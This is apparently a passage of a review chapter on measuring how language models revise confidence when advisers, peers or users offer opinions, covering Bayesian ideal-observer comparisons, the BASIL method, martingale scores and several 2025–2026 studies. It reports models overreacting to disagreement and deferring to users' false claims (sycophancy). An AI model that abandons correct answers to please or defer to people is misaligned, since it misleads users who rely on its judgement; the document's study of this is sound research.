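Confidence can be lower after a switch even without social pressure. In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*, people judged an uncertain environment without other people's opinions to respond to. They were less confident when they switched than when they repeated their previous response, even after the analysis accounted for the strength of the evidence.

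The same shift in log-odds can also produce different combinations of answer change and confidence change, depending on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a question has two options and reading the peers' answers always lowers the log-odds of the model's initial answer by 2. If the model starts at 95%, it keeps its answer and its confidence falls to 72%. If it starts at 80%, it switches and has 65% confidence in the new answer. If it starts at 60%, it switches and its stated confidence rises to 83%.

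A combination of answer change and confidence change is more informative when researchers compare how often it occurs in different conditions. If the model changes its answer and becomes less confident in 20% of cases after an expert panel asserts an option, and in 18% when the same assertion has no source, the experts' titles can account for little of that pattern.

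## Checking the change against Bayes' rule when the source's accuracy is stated

A fall in confidence from 80% to 55% may be too large, too small or exactly right, depending on how reliable the source is. When the prompt states the source's accuracy, researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the confidence should change. They start from the model's first confidence reading, work out the confidence that a perfect reasoner, called the ideal observer, would reach, and compare it with the model's second reading.

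### The calculation for one adviser

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in A on a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks B. If A is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 0.3. If B is right, the adviser has answered correctly, which happens with probability 0.7. So:

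odds of A = (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) = 4 × 0.43 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.63. The ideal observer keeps A but is much less sure of it. If the adviser had picked A instead, the observer's confidence in A would have risen to 0.90. Both changes have a magnitude of 0.85 in log-odds.

With two options, the ideal observer switches answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the observer is 80% confident, a disagreeing adviser who is right 70% of the time won't change its answer, but one who is right 90% of the time will, by lowering that confidence to 31%.

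The same adviser's disagreement is stronger evidence on a question with more options, because an adviser who is wrong could have picked any of several wrong answers and is less likely to have landed on B by mistake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general form. If the adviser's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the log-odds of the asserted option rise by:

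ln(r/(1−r)) + ln(K−1)

where r is the adviser's accuracy and K the number of options. Suppose a model gives A 80%, B 10%, C 6% and D 4%, and the 70% adviser picks B. Confidence in A should fall to 50%, not 63%, while B rises to 44%. If B is a common misconception, the adviser's mistakes don't fall evenly, and the evidence for B is weaker than the formula implies.

### Six peers who agree

Suppose the model again has 80% confidence in A with two options, and six peers all pick B. Each is right 60% of the time. If they reached their answers independently, each multiplies the odds of A by 0.4/0.6:

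odds of A = 4 × (0.4/0.6)⁶ = 0.35

If the six peers answered independently, confidence in A should fall to 26%, so the model should switch. If all six are repeating one source, the likelihood ratio applies only once, confidence should fall only to 73%, and the model should keep A. As in the opening example, the strength of agreement as evidence depends on how the peers are related, so a prompt that states only each peer's accuracy doesn't determine the right answer. Economists call the mistake of ignoring such links correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes agreement as "mistakenly interpreted as independent corroboration".

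Most real groups fall between these extremes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the intermediate cases for sources that each issue three reports. Every report is right 65% of the time, and the degree of dependence is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The last column below applies the paper's values to a model that starts with 80% confidence in A and reads six reports for B, three from each of two unrelated sources.

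| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Confidence in A should fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 independent reports | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 45% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |

A correlation of 0.3 between peers' errors removes almost half the value of three reports. Researchers who use real agents as peers can estimate this correlation beforehand by running the agents on questions with known answers and checking how often they are wrong together.

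Multiplying likelihood ratios suits peers who each report an answer. When peers report probabilities that already rest on shared knowledge, averaging their log-odds may be more sensible. If two agents are both 80% confident in A, averaging leaves them at 80%, while adding their log-odds takes them to 94%. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, identify a film from descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new tag and then read its neighbours' probabilities. The agents' probabilities stayed close to those from a formula that applies Bayes' rule to the tag and then averages the neighbours' log-probabilities with equal weights. The study tested no other formula, so we can't tell whether adding would have fitted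 worse.

Philosophers disagree about how a person should respond when an equally capable peer reaches a different conclusion. Suppose two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different figures. Conciliatory views require both to become much less confident, and the strictest version requires them to give the two answers equal weight. Steadfast views allow the friend who did the sum correctly to stay confident, because the disagreement doesn't make the sum any less correct. The ideal observer is conciliatory by construction. If it is 80% confident and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees, its confidence falls to exactly 50%, however good its original reasoning was. A defender of the steadfast view would object that the calculation reduces the reasoning to one number. For a language model, this objection is partly about measurement, since a model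 that has worked out a sum correctly should have started well above 80%.

### The latitude experiment

Kumaran and colleagues directly compared models with an ideal observer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true latitude, which kept the model's accuracy at about 75%. The second prompt described another language model, supposedly trained on the same dataset, and stated the probability that that model's answer was right. The researchers invented this adviser and chose its answer to agree or disagree with Gemma's.

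Across conditions, the adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx", and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Gemma's first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Gemma answered the same 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions (3 × 6 × 2).

By hiding the model's first answer from it, Kumaran and colleagues could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because people remember what they chose. The study took all its confidence readings from temperature-scaled token probabilities.

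They compared Gemma's final confidence in its initial option with the ideal observer's, sorting the trials into bins by ideal confidence:

score = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (observedₘ − idealₘ)

Here nₘ is the number of trials in bin m and N is the total. A positive score means that the model is more confident in its initial option than it should be, and a negative score that it is less confident. (The formula in the paper subtracts in the other order, but the reported values follow this definition.)

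| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

The score of +0.210 reflects the rise in confidence, described earlier, that came from seeing the first answer without any advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for favouring an option because one has already chosen it. The bias also made Gemma less likely to change its answer. Gemma switched in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it switched in 85.0% of trials with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

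For each trial in which Gemma's first answer was hidden, the researchers divided the actual change in its confidence by the change an ideal observer would make under Bayes' rule. The ratio was 1.1 for supporting advice and 2.58 for opposing advice.

In the worked case with two options, the ideal fall in confidence in A is 17 points, from 80% to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large is 43 points, which leaves 37% on A and 63% on B, so the model switches to B when it should only have become less sure of A. A fall to 37% would be justified if the adviser were right 87% of the time instead of 70%.

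The 2.58 is an average, and ratios like this need careful interpretation. A ratio can be very large when the ideal change is tiny, and it is undefined for an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose answer should change nothing. The 100% ceiling on confidence also limits the ratio for supporting advice. From 80%, supporting advice at 70% accuracy should raise confidence by about 10 points, and only 20 points are left, so the ratio can't exceed 1.9. The ceiling doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, though. Applying the two reported ratios to the worked case and converting the changes to log-odds, which have no ceiling, gives ratios of 2.3 for opposing advice and 1.1 for supporting advice.

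The switching rates support a similar conclusion without any ratios. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma almost always switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level, and rarely if it was above. At stated accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the switching rate dropped below half at initial confidences of 77%, 92% and 96%. An ideal observer would also have a sharp threshold, but it would equal the adviser's stated accuracy. Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser described as guessing at random unless it was more than about 77% sure of its own.

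### Two biases that partly cancel

When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, its score of +0.086 combined a large boost from seeing that answer with a large overreaction to the advice. The two effects partly cancelled, so the result looks like mild overconfidence. After subtracting the average boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice had 2.0 times its warranted effect. Most experiments leave the first answer in the conversation, so they measure only the combined result. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the combined score was +0.007, and a researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the model weighed disagreement almost perfectly.

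Copying alone does not explain why the visible answer matters. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. If the model were only copying, it should have kept the wrong answer as often as it kept its own, but it changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real first answer. The bias also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes the prompt listed, so it does not depend on the answer being in the prompt while the relevant knowledge is in the model's weights.

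Attributing the visible answer to another language model removed the difference. The model switched in 31.3% of trials with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. The model would then count that evidence twice, because it can still answer the question from the same knowledge.

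Gemma gave supporting advice about the right weight and opposing advice far too much. This doesn't fit a simple account based on confirmation bias, which would predict too much weight on supporting advice and too little on opposing advice. The evidence on supporting advice comes from the trials with a hidden first answer, because of the ceiling effect described earlier.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that plain sycophancy doesn't explain the asymmetry, because they expect it to exaggerate the effects of agreement and disagreement alike. This argument is weaker, because a model could overweight all advice equally and still produce the asymmetry if it also underweighted its own initial confidence. Kawada and Kellis describe a model's final log-odds as its initial log-odds multiplied by a weight, plus the effect of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule the weight should be 1, but they measured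 weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models answering arithmetic questions.

In the worked case, a model that weights its initial log-odds at 0.65 and any advice at 1.7 times its proper strength would end at 37% after disagreement and 91% after agreement, the same values that the ratios of 2.58 and 1.1 produce. One case built from averages can't establish that Gemma does this, but it shows that the asymmetry doesn't require any special sensitivity to criticism. To separate the two explanations, researchers can plot final log-odds against initial log-odds for agreeing and disagreeing advice of the same stated accuracy. If the model discounts its own initial confidence, both lines will have a slope below 1.

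The overreaction to opposing advice also appeared in the other two models for which Kumaran and colleagues could calculate it:

| Model | Opposing advice (ratio) | Supporting advice (ratio) | Score, no advice, answer hidden | Score, opposing advice, answer hidden | Score, opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | +0.001 | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.079 | −0.338 | +0.007 |
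| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.154 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

GPT-4o's confidence in its initial option fell by 15 points even without advice, which left it about half as far below the ideal as it was with a disagreeing adviser. The ratios for hidden answers don't subtract this fall, so GPT-4o's ratio of 2.44 probably overstates its response to disagreement. Seeing its first answer also made GPT-4o only slightly less likely to switch. With a disagreeing adviser, it switched in 83.8% of trials when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden. The balance between the two biases evidently differs from model to model. The researchers had no logits for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but seeing its first answer also lowered its switching rate, from 42.6% to 18.1%.

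### Evidence from newer models

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran the closest test on newer models. They put general knowledge questions with four options to Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two small open-weight models that reason before answering. The prompt described a predictor with a stated accuracy whose mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, and gave the predictor's answer. For each question, they compared the model's answers over 200 runs with its answers when the prompt mentioned no predictor. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of the predicted option.

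| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards the predicted option almost regardless of the predictor's stated accuracy, even when it was 0%, which should rule the option out. Yet they moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought it was wrong. They could therefore respond to whether a statement supported or opposed an option, but they made little use of the stated accuracy.

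The result also depends heavily on the stated accuracy. At 95%, Qwen's change is almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives, so a study that tested only 95% would find no error. Gemma overreacts at 50% and underreacts at 75%. A test should therefore use several stated accuracies, including chance, because the ideal change at chance is zero whatever the model's initial confidence.

The small models behaved as Bayes' rule requires in one respect. When Guo and colleagues attributed suggestions to a professor, a friend or a dog, the average change in log-odds was about the same from any starting probability between 10% and 90%. The slopes of final on initial log-odds were between 0.9 and 1.1, well above the weights that Kawada and Kellis found. The two studies used different tasks and also measured confidence differently. Kawada and Kellis read the probability of an answer as the model writes it,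 while Guo and colleagues counted finished answers after the model had reasoned.

Much stronger models can do the calculation nearly perfectly when the prompt contains every number they need. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the prior probability, the accuracy of the reports and the dependence between them, and asked for the resulting probability. In one condition, they told the models to count each source only once. When the reports are independent, perfectly following this instruction discards useful evidence and produces a mean squared error of 0.0441. The instruction increased the two models' errors by 0.0440 and 0.0441, so their answers without it must have been almost exactly right. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when each source's reports were copies, as we would expect if it had been counting copies as separate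 evidence.

This tests probability arithmetic with a prior that the researchers supply. In a peer experiment, the prior is the model's own confidence about a fact, which the model has to judge before it can combine it with other evidence. A model that can calculate 63% from a stated 80% and 70% may not lower its confidence to 63% when it is itself 80% sure.

Other evidence on whether models overreact is mixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing which experiments to run next drew more from new data than a rational agent would. In simulated trials where models judged guilt from successive pieces of evidence, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found rough agreement with Bayes' rule, with deviations that persisted even when the prompt told the models to apply the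 rule. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B began with changes of about the right size and later changed too little. None of these experiments involved an adviser of stated accuracy disagreeing with the model, so they don't directly contradict the latitude results.

Newer studies also give some evidence on the choice-supportive bias. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-VL-8B answered maths questions again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in view, its token probabilities rose to near certainty after one round. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the answer from that of the reasoning, which would make the same answer likely even without the bias. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the bias varied greatly with the prompt and might be weaker in larger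 models. None of these studies repeats the full latitude experiment, with hidden answers and stated accuracies, on a leading 2026 model. The ratio of 2.58 was measured on one 2025 model, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current ones.

### When the ideal observer may be wrong

A departure from the ideal observer counts as an error only if the ideal observer has the right inputs. One input is the source's stated accuracy, which a model may reasonably doubt. In Kumaran and colleagues' opposing condition, the adviser always disagreed with Gemma, so an adviser described as 100% accurate contradicted about 1,500 of Gemma's correct answers. A model that knew the answer had good reason to reject that description. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports an experiment in which people received AI recommendations, explains that if a person can attribute any reliability to a source,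 Bayes' rule can justify any change between two probabilities that are neither 0 nor 1.

A model that discounts a claim of 70% accuracy would normally assume an accuracy closer to chance, so it should change its confidence by less than the formula gives. Discounting could therefore explain why Gemma 4 E2B reacted so little to a predictor described as 95% accurate, but it makes the overreaction in the latitude experiment harder to justify. When the stated accuracy is at chance, discounting could instead justify a larger change than the formula gives, because a model might infer that nobody would mention a useless predictor and so treat its answer as somewhat informative. Researchers can test whether discounting explains a result by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the described adviser is to be right, and then repeating the calculation with that figure.

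The calculation also assumes that the adviser and the model make their mistakes independently, although the latitude prompt said that both had trained on the same dataset. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the adviser is wrong on 25% of the questions that the model gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. The adviser is still right 70% of the time, but disagreement should lower confidence in A only to 67%, and agreement should raise it only to 86%. Under these assumptions, Gemma would overreact to opposing advice more than reported, and it would also overreact to supporting advice.

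The other input is the initial confidence. If it is too high, a justified fall can look excessive, as in the earlier example of B and D. An adviser who is right 70% of the time would justify a fall to 37% if the correct starting point were 57%, so the model would have to be overconfident by 23 points. Gemma 3 12B's average calibration error was 9 points after temperature scaling, and an error of that size could explain some of the excess in the worked case but not most of it. GPT-4o's error was 14 points, which could explain more. With unscaled token probabilities or stated confidence, the error can easily exceed 23 points, and the comparison with Bayes' rule then can't distinguish deference from an inaccurate measure of initial confidence.

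The main comparison also used only questions with two options. For four-option factual questions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's responses, with separate weights for agreement, disagreement and a visible first answer. The fitted model then predicted Gemma's confidence well on multiple-choice maths problems, which is good evidence that the same influences operate with more than two options. But the weights describe only how Gemma responded, so they don't show how far each response was from the ideal.

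## Checking the change when the source's accuracy is unknown

Most exposures don't state how accurate the source is. A prompt may say only that a colleague thinks the answer is D. If a model is 80% confident in B on a two-option question, its confidence should fall to 77% if the colleague is right 55% of the time, and to 17% if the colleague is right 95% of the time. Any confidence level between those figures would be correct for some plausible colleague, so the researcher has no single ideal observer to compare the model with.

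When researchers don't know how accurate the source is, they can still check the model's change in confidence in two ways. They can change only who holds the opinion, which shows whether the model gives one source more weight than another. They can also ask the model for several related probabilities and check whether these obey the rules of probability together. BASIL, the method that Atwell and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, does both.

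### The BASIL method

BASIL starts with an uncertain outcome X and relevant evidence E. In one example, X is that Anna acted morally when she skipped a friend's wedding because it was too far away, and E is that she supports three children and can't take any more days off work. The model answers each of the following questions with a single number (the figures here are invented).

| Question | Example reading |
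|---|---|
| How likely is X? | 40% |
| How likely is E? | 20% |
| If X is true, how likely is E? | 30% |
| Suppose E is true. How likely is X? | 60% |
| A third party believes X because of E. How likely is X? | 67% |
| The user believes X because of E. How likely is X? | 69% |

By Bayes' rule, the first three readings imply a value for the fourth, called the implied posterior:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X) × P(X) / P(E) = 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.60

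The model in the example is therefore coherent when nobody offers an opinion. The last three questions are the method's three conditions: no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues use them to calculate two main measures. The log-odds change is the log-odds with an opinion minus the log-odds without it, and shows how far the opinion moves the model. The second measure is the change in Bayesian error, which is the root mean square distance between the model's readings and the implied posteriors. Subtracting the error without the opinion from the error with it shows whether the opinion moves the model towards or away from the implied posterior. In the example, the user's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.40 and the error from 0 to 0.09.

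Neither measure requires a correct answer, so BASIL can use questions that have none. Atwell and colleagues asked models to predict how a conversation would end after seeing part of it, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. In the last task, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place. In the other two, an OpenAI model wrote evidence meant to make the outcome more likely.

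### How far an opinion moves the models

GPT-4o mini's log-odds rose by 0.40 when the user held the opinion, which would raise a confidence of 60% to 69%. They rose by 0.32 when a third party held the same opinion, which would raise 60% to 67%, so only 0.08 of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5's total shift was only 0.15, which would raise 60% to 64%.

These shifts are easier to judge when converted to the source accuracy that would justify them. On a yes-or-no question, a change of 0.40 is correct for an independent source that is right 60% of the time, and a change of 0.32 is correct for one that is right 58% of the time. GPT-4o mini therefore responded as if users were right 60% of the time and strangers 58%, neither of which is absurd. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, moved by 1.16, which would be correct for a user who is right 76% of the time.

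But the opinions in BASIL aren't independent of the evidence, because the prompt gives E as the person's reason for believing X. If the model already accepts E, learning that someone concluded X from it adds little evidence, so even a small shift in the model's confidence may be too large.

The question without an opinion also includes an instruction to suppose that E is true, while the other two usually mention E only as somebody's reason. The third-party question therefore differs from the one without an opinion both in including an opinion and in how it presents the evidence. The user and third-party questions differ only in who holds the opinion, so the difference of 0.08 between them is easier to interpret than the total of 0.40.

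### Whether a user deserves more weight than a stranger

A model that gives extra weight to the user's opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic. A user who asks how a negotiation will end may have taken part in it and may know things that a stranger doesn't.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this explanation for small models. The researchers gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions and an opinion that was always wrong. The models agreed with it 13.6% more on average when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". If the models had been crediting users with knowledge, a user who claimed to be a professor should have had more influence than a beginner. But the user's stated expertise changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4%. The researchers also examined the internal representations of two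 models and found that they were much the same for beginners and experts, so the models may have been unable to use the information.

Newer models do respond to a source's credentials. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on questions they had answered correctly. Each prompt asserted the wrong option that another model had found most plausible, and the researchers varied who asserted it. The user had more influence than a neutral third party, but apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, had far more than the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

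Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so the models evidently don't need an audience to defer. However, both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed much of the reason to please anyone. In the study by Bito and colleagues, where the choice of fruit had no correct answer, most models did conform more when others could see their votes.

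A small response to the user can also reflect poor judgement. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, paired with suggestions of the right answer, so that half of all suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted the user more often than Sonnet 5 did, but it hardly distinguished the user from a much better source.

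The difference between the two models could reflect how firmly each holds to its first answer. Instructions that warned a model only about deferring to users also made it less likely to follow trustworthy sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four models. A study that reports only the response to users could therefore make a stubborn model look independent. It should include a source that should change the model's answer, and it should measure confidence, because counts of adopted answers miss any shift in Opus 5's confidence that is too small to change its answer.

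### Why an opinion can reduce the error

When the researchers in BASIL asked for a single percentage, the user's opinion shifted every model's answers but didn't consistently make the models less coherent. The overall change in Bayesian error ranged from a fall of 0.032 for Mistral 7B to a rise of 0.059 for Llama 3.2 1B. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites BASIL as showing that models over-update towards users' beliefs, but this is true only in some cases.

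Whether a user's opinion reduces or increases the model's error depends on the model's confidence before it read the opinion. Suppose the implied posterior is 60%, but the model says 50% because it has underweighted the evidence. An opinion that adds 0.40 to the log-odds brings it to 60%, and the error disappears. If the model has overweighted the evidence and says 70%, the same opinion takes it to 78%, and the error grows from 10 points to 18. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in all six models. The opinion reduced the error by 0.087 to 0.355 where a model had updated too little, and increased it by 0.032 to 0.213 where the model had updated too far. As explained earlier for GPT-4o mini, the way they sorted the cases guaranteed the increases.

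Atwell and colleagues describe the reductions as accidental, because social pressure moves a model that has updated too little towards the rational answer for the wrong reason. In BASIL, the person always believes the outcome that the evidence is supposed to support, so the opinion pushes the same way as the evidence. An opinion against the evidence would push such a model even further from the implied posterior. A study that included both kinds of opinion could show whether a model uses the evidence better when someone has an opinion about it, or just moves towards whatever the person believes.

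### Objections to the implied posterior

The most serious objection is that the implied posterior doesn't account for the opinion. It is the probability of X given E, while the model's answer in the other conditions is the probability of X given both E and the fact that someone believes X. The two should differ if that belief is any evidence about X. If a model starts at the implied 60% and correctly moves to 65% because the user is slightly informative, its measured "error" rises by 5 points.

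A researcher can reduce this problem by asking the model two more questions about how likely the user would be to hold this opinion, one supposing X is true and the other supposing X is false. Both questions should also assume E, since the opinion may depend on it. If the answers are 70% and 50%, the opinion should add ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, to the log-odds of X. A shift of 0.40 would then be nearly coherent. The answers may overestimate the user's accuracy, but the calculation no longer counts every shift in response to an opinion as a mistake.

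The implied posterior is also sensitive to small errors, because it combines three probabilities elicited from the model. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 50%, and E a probability of 40% if X is true. If it gives E an overall probability of 30%, the implied posterior is 67%. At 25% it is 80%, and at 20% it is 100%. A model that rounds to multiples of five could give any of these three overall probabilities for E. Among the uncalibrated results, 16.7% of the implied posteriors were exactly 0% or 100%. Another 6.3% were undefined because the calculation required dividing by zero, and Atwell and colleagues left those out.

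The results also vary with how the researcher asks for the probabilities. Atwell and colleagues tried asking for a single percentage, sampling five percentages, and asking how many times the model would give a certain answer if asked repeatedly. The table shows the log-odds change caused by the user's opinion under each method, before calibration.

| Model | Single percentage | Five sampled percentages | Imagined repetitions |
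|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.16 | +0.48 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.55 | +0.46 | +1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.40 | +0.56 | +0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

GPT-4o mini's shift more than doubles between the first column and the last, and Llama 3.2 1B's changes direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifts less than GPT-4o mini under all three methods, so the ordering of those two models is fairly secure, but the size of each shift is not. The user's opinion also reduced GPT-4o mini's error by different amounts, 0.162 with imagined repetitions and 0.012 with a single percentage.

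A model can satisfy Bayes' rule exactly and still be sure of something false, if it assesses the evidence in a way that fits its mistake. In the first version of their study, Atwell and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in Bayesian error and changes in the Brier score.

They reply that they measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not their accuracy or any inner belief. This answers the last objection, since a model that contradicts itself has a fault whatever the truth is. It doesn't answer the first, because a model that changes its confidence when it learns of a new opinion hasn't contradicted itself. The log-odds change and the comparison between user and third party avoid that problem and are the more useful parts of the method for studying deference.

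### Calibration and training

Atwell and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the Bayesian error. The first adjusts the model's probabilities after it has given them. Adjusting only the initial probabilities to match real outcomes increased the error, because the later probabilities were still on the old scale. Rescaling the later probabilities to match the adjusted initial ones reduced the error, with and without the user's opinion. This method needs known outcomes only for the initial probabilities.

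The second remedy trains the model, either on answers that agree with Bayes' rule or to prefer more consistent answers. Both kinds of training significantly reduced Bayesian error in small Llama models, but their effect on deference is less clear. After the first kind, the user's opinion moved Llama 3.2 1B by 0.03, down from 1.16, when the model gave a single percentage, but by 0.77, up from 0.48, when the researchers took five samples.

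The training also used the same target whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's, so it rewards a model for ignoring all opinions, even informed ones. Given what Shapira and colleagues found about warnings against deference, researchers should check that a model trained this way still responds to reliable sources.

### Coherence across many updates

Other coherence tests measure patterns across many updates. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For example, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They compared this with the change implied by the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's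 name. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and implied changes in log-odds.

Llama 3.1 8B had a coefficient of 0.74, but the slope of its observed changes on the implied ones was only 0.46, where perfect updating would give 1. Its changes followed the right pattern but were less than half as large as they should have been. A correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size, so researchers should report the slope too. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient. Larger models had higher coefficients, but the study covered only models without chat training, up to about 15 billion parameters.

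*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* extends the coefficient to stated probabilities. In its games, the evidence is an opponent's move, and the researchers take the likelihood of each move from the model playing the opponent. When the peers in a study of peer influence are real agents, researchers could similarly measure how often those agents name D when D is right and when it is wrong.

A different test requires no likelihoods. If a model updates rationally, its current confidence shouldn't predict whether its confidence will rise or fall, because any predictable change should already be part of the current reading. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a line through the changes:

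change in confidence = β₀ + β₁ × initial confidence

The score is β₁, which should be zero. At a score of 0.10, a model that starts at 80% will on average move 5 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 30%, so its confidence tends to move in the direction it already leans. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. They measured it in six models reasoning step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model judged the confidence expressed at each step. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores.

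A score above zero doesn't always mean that the model updates badly. Suppose a model says 60% on questions where the true chance is 80%, and 40% on questions where it is 20%. Good evidence will tend to raise the first group and lower the second, so even perfect updating gives a positive score. Regression to the mean lowers the score and can hide entrenchment.

The test also assumes that the researcher didn't choose the evidence based on the model's answer. If six simulated peers always contradict the model, a fall in its confidence is predictable from the setup. The score is therefore better suited to groups of real agents, whose answers only sometimes agree with the model's. He et al. studied models' own reasoning and left responses to outside evidence for later work.

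### Evidence of differing quality

A researcher who can't say how far confidence should move may still know which way it should move. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested three such expectations on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged. They placed different passages before a question and recorded the model's stated confidence and accuracy. The table gives the results for science questions.

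| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Correct explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| False explanation | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Explanation from another question | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

Correct explanations raised confidence, as they should. Adding contradictory sentences made almost no difference, although a careful reader might be less sure of a passage that contradicts itself. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence even more than false ones. They also lowered accuracy, so the models had some reason to be less sure, but text about another subject shouldn't have affected their answers.

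The results for false explanations are harder to interpret because the confidence reading refers to whichever answer the model gives. On maths problems, a false explanation raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model probably often adopted the answer in the passage and was confident in that, rather than becoming surer of its initial answer despite contrary evidence. Tracking its confidence in the initial answer would show which happened.

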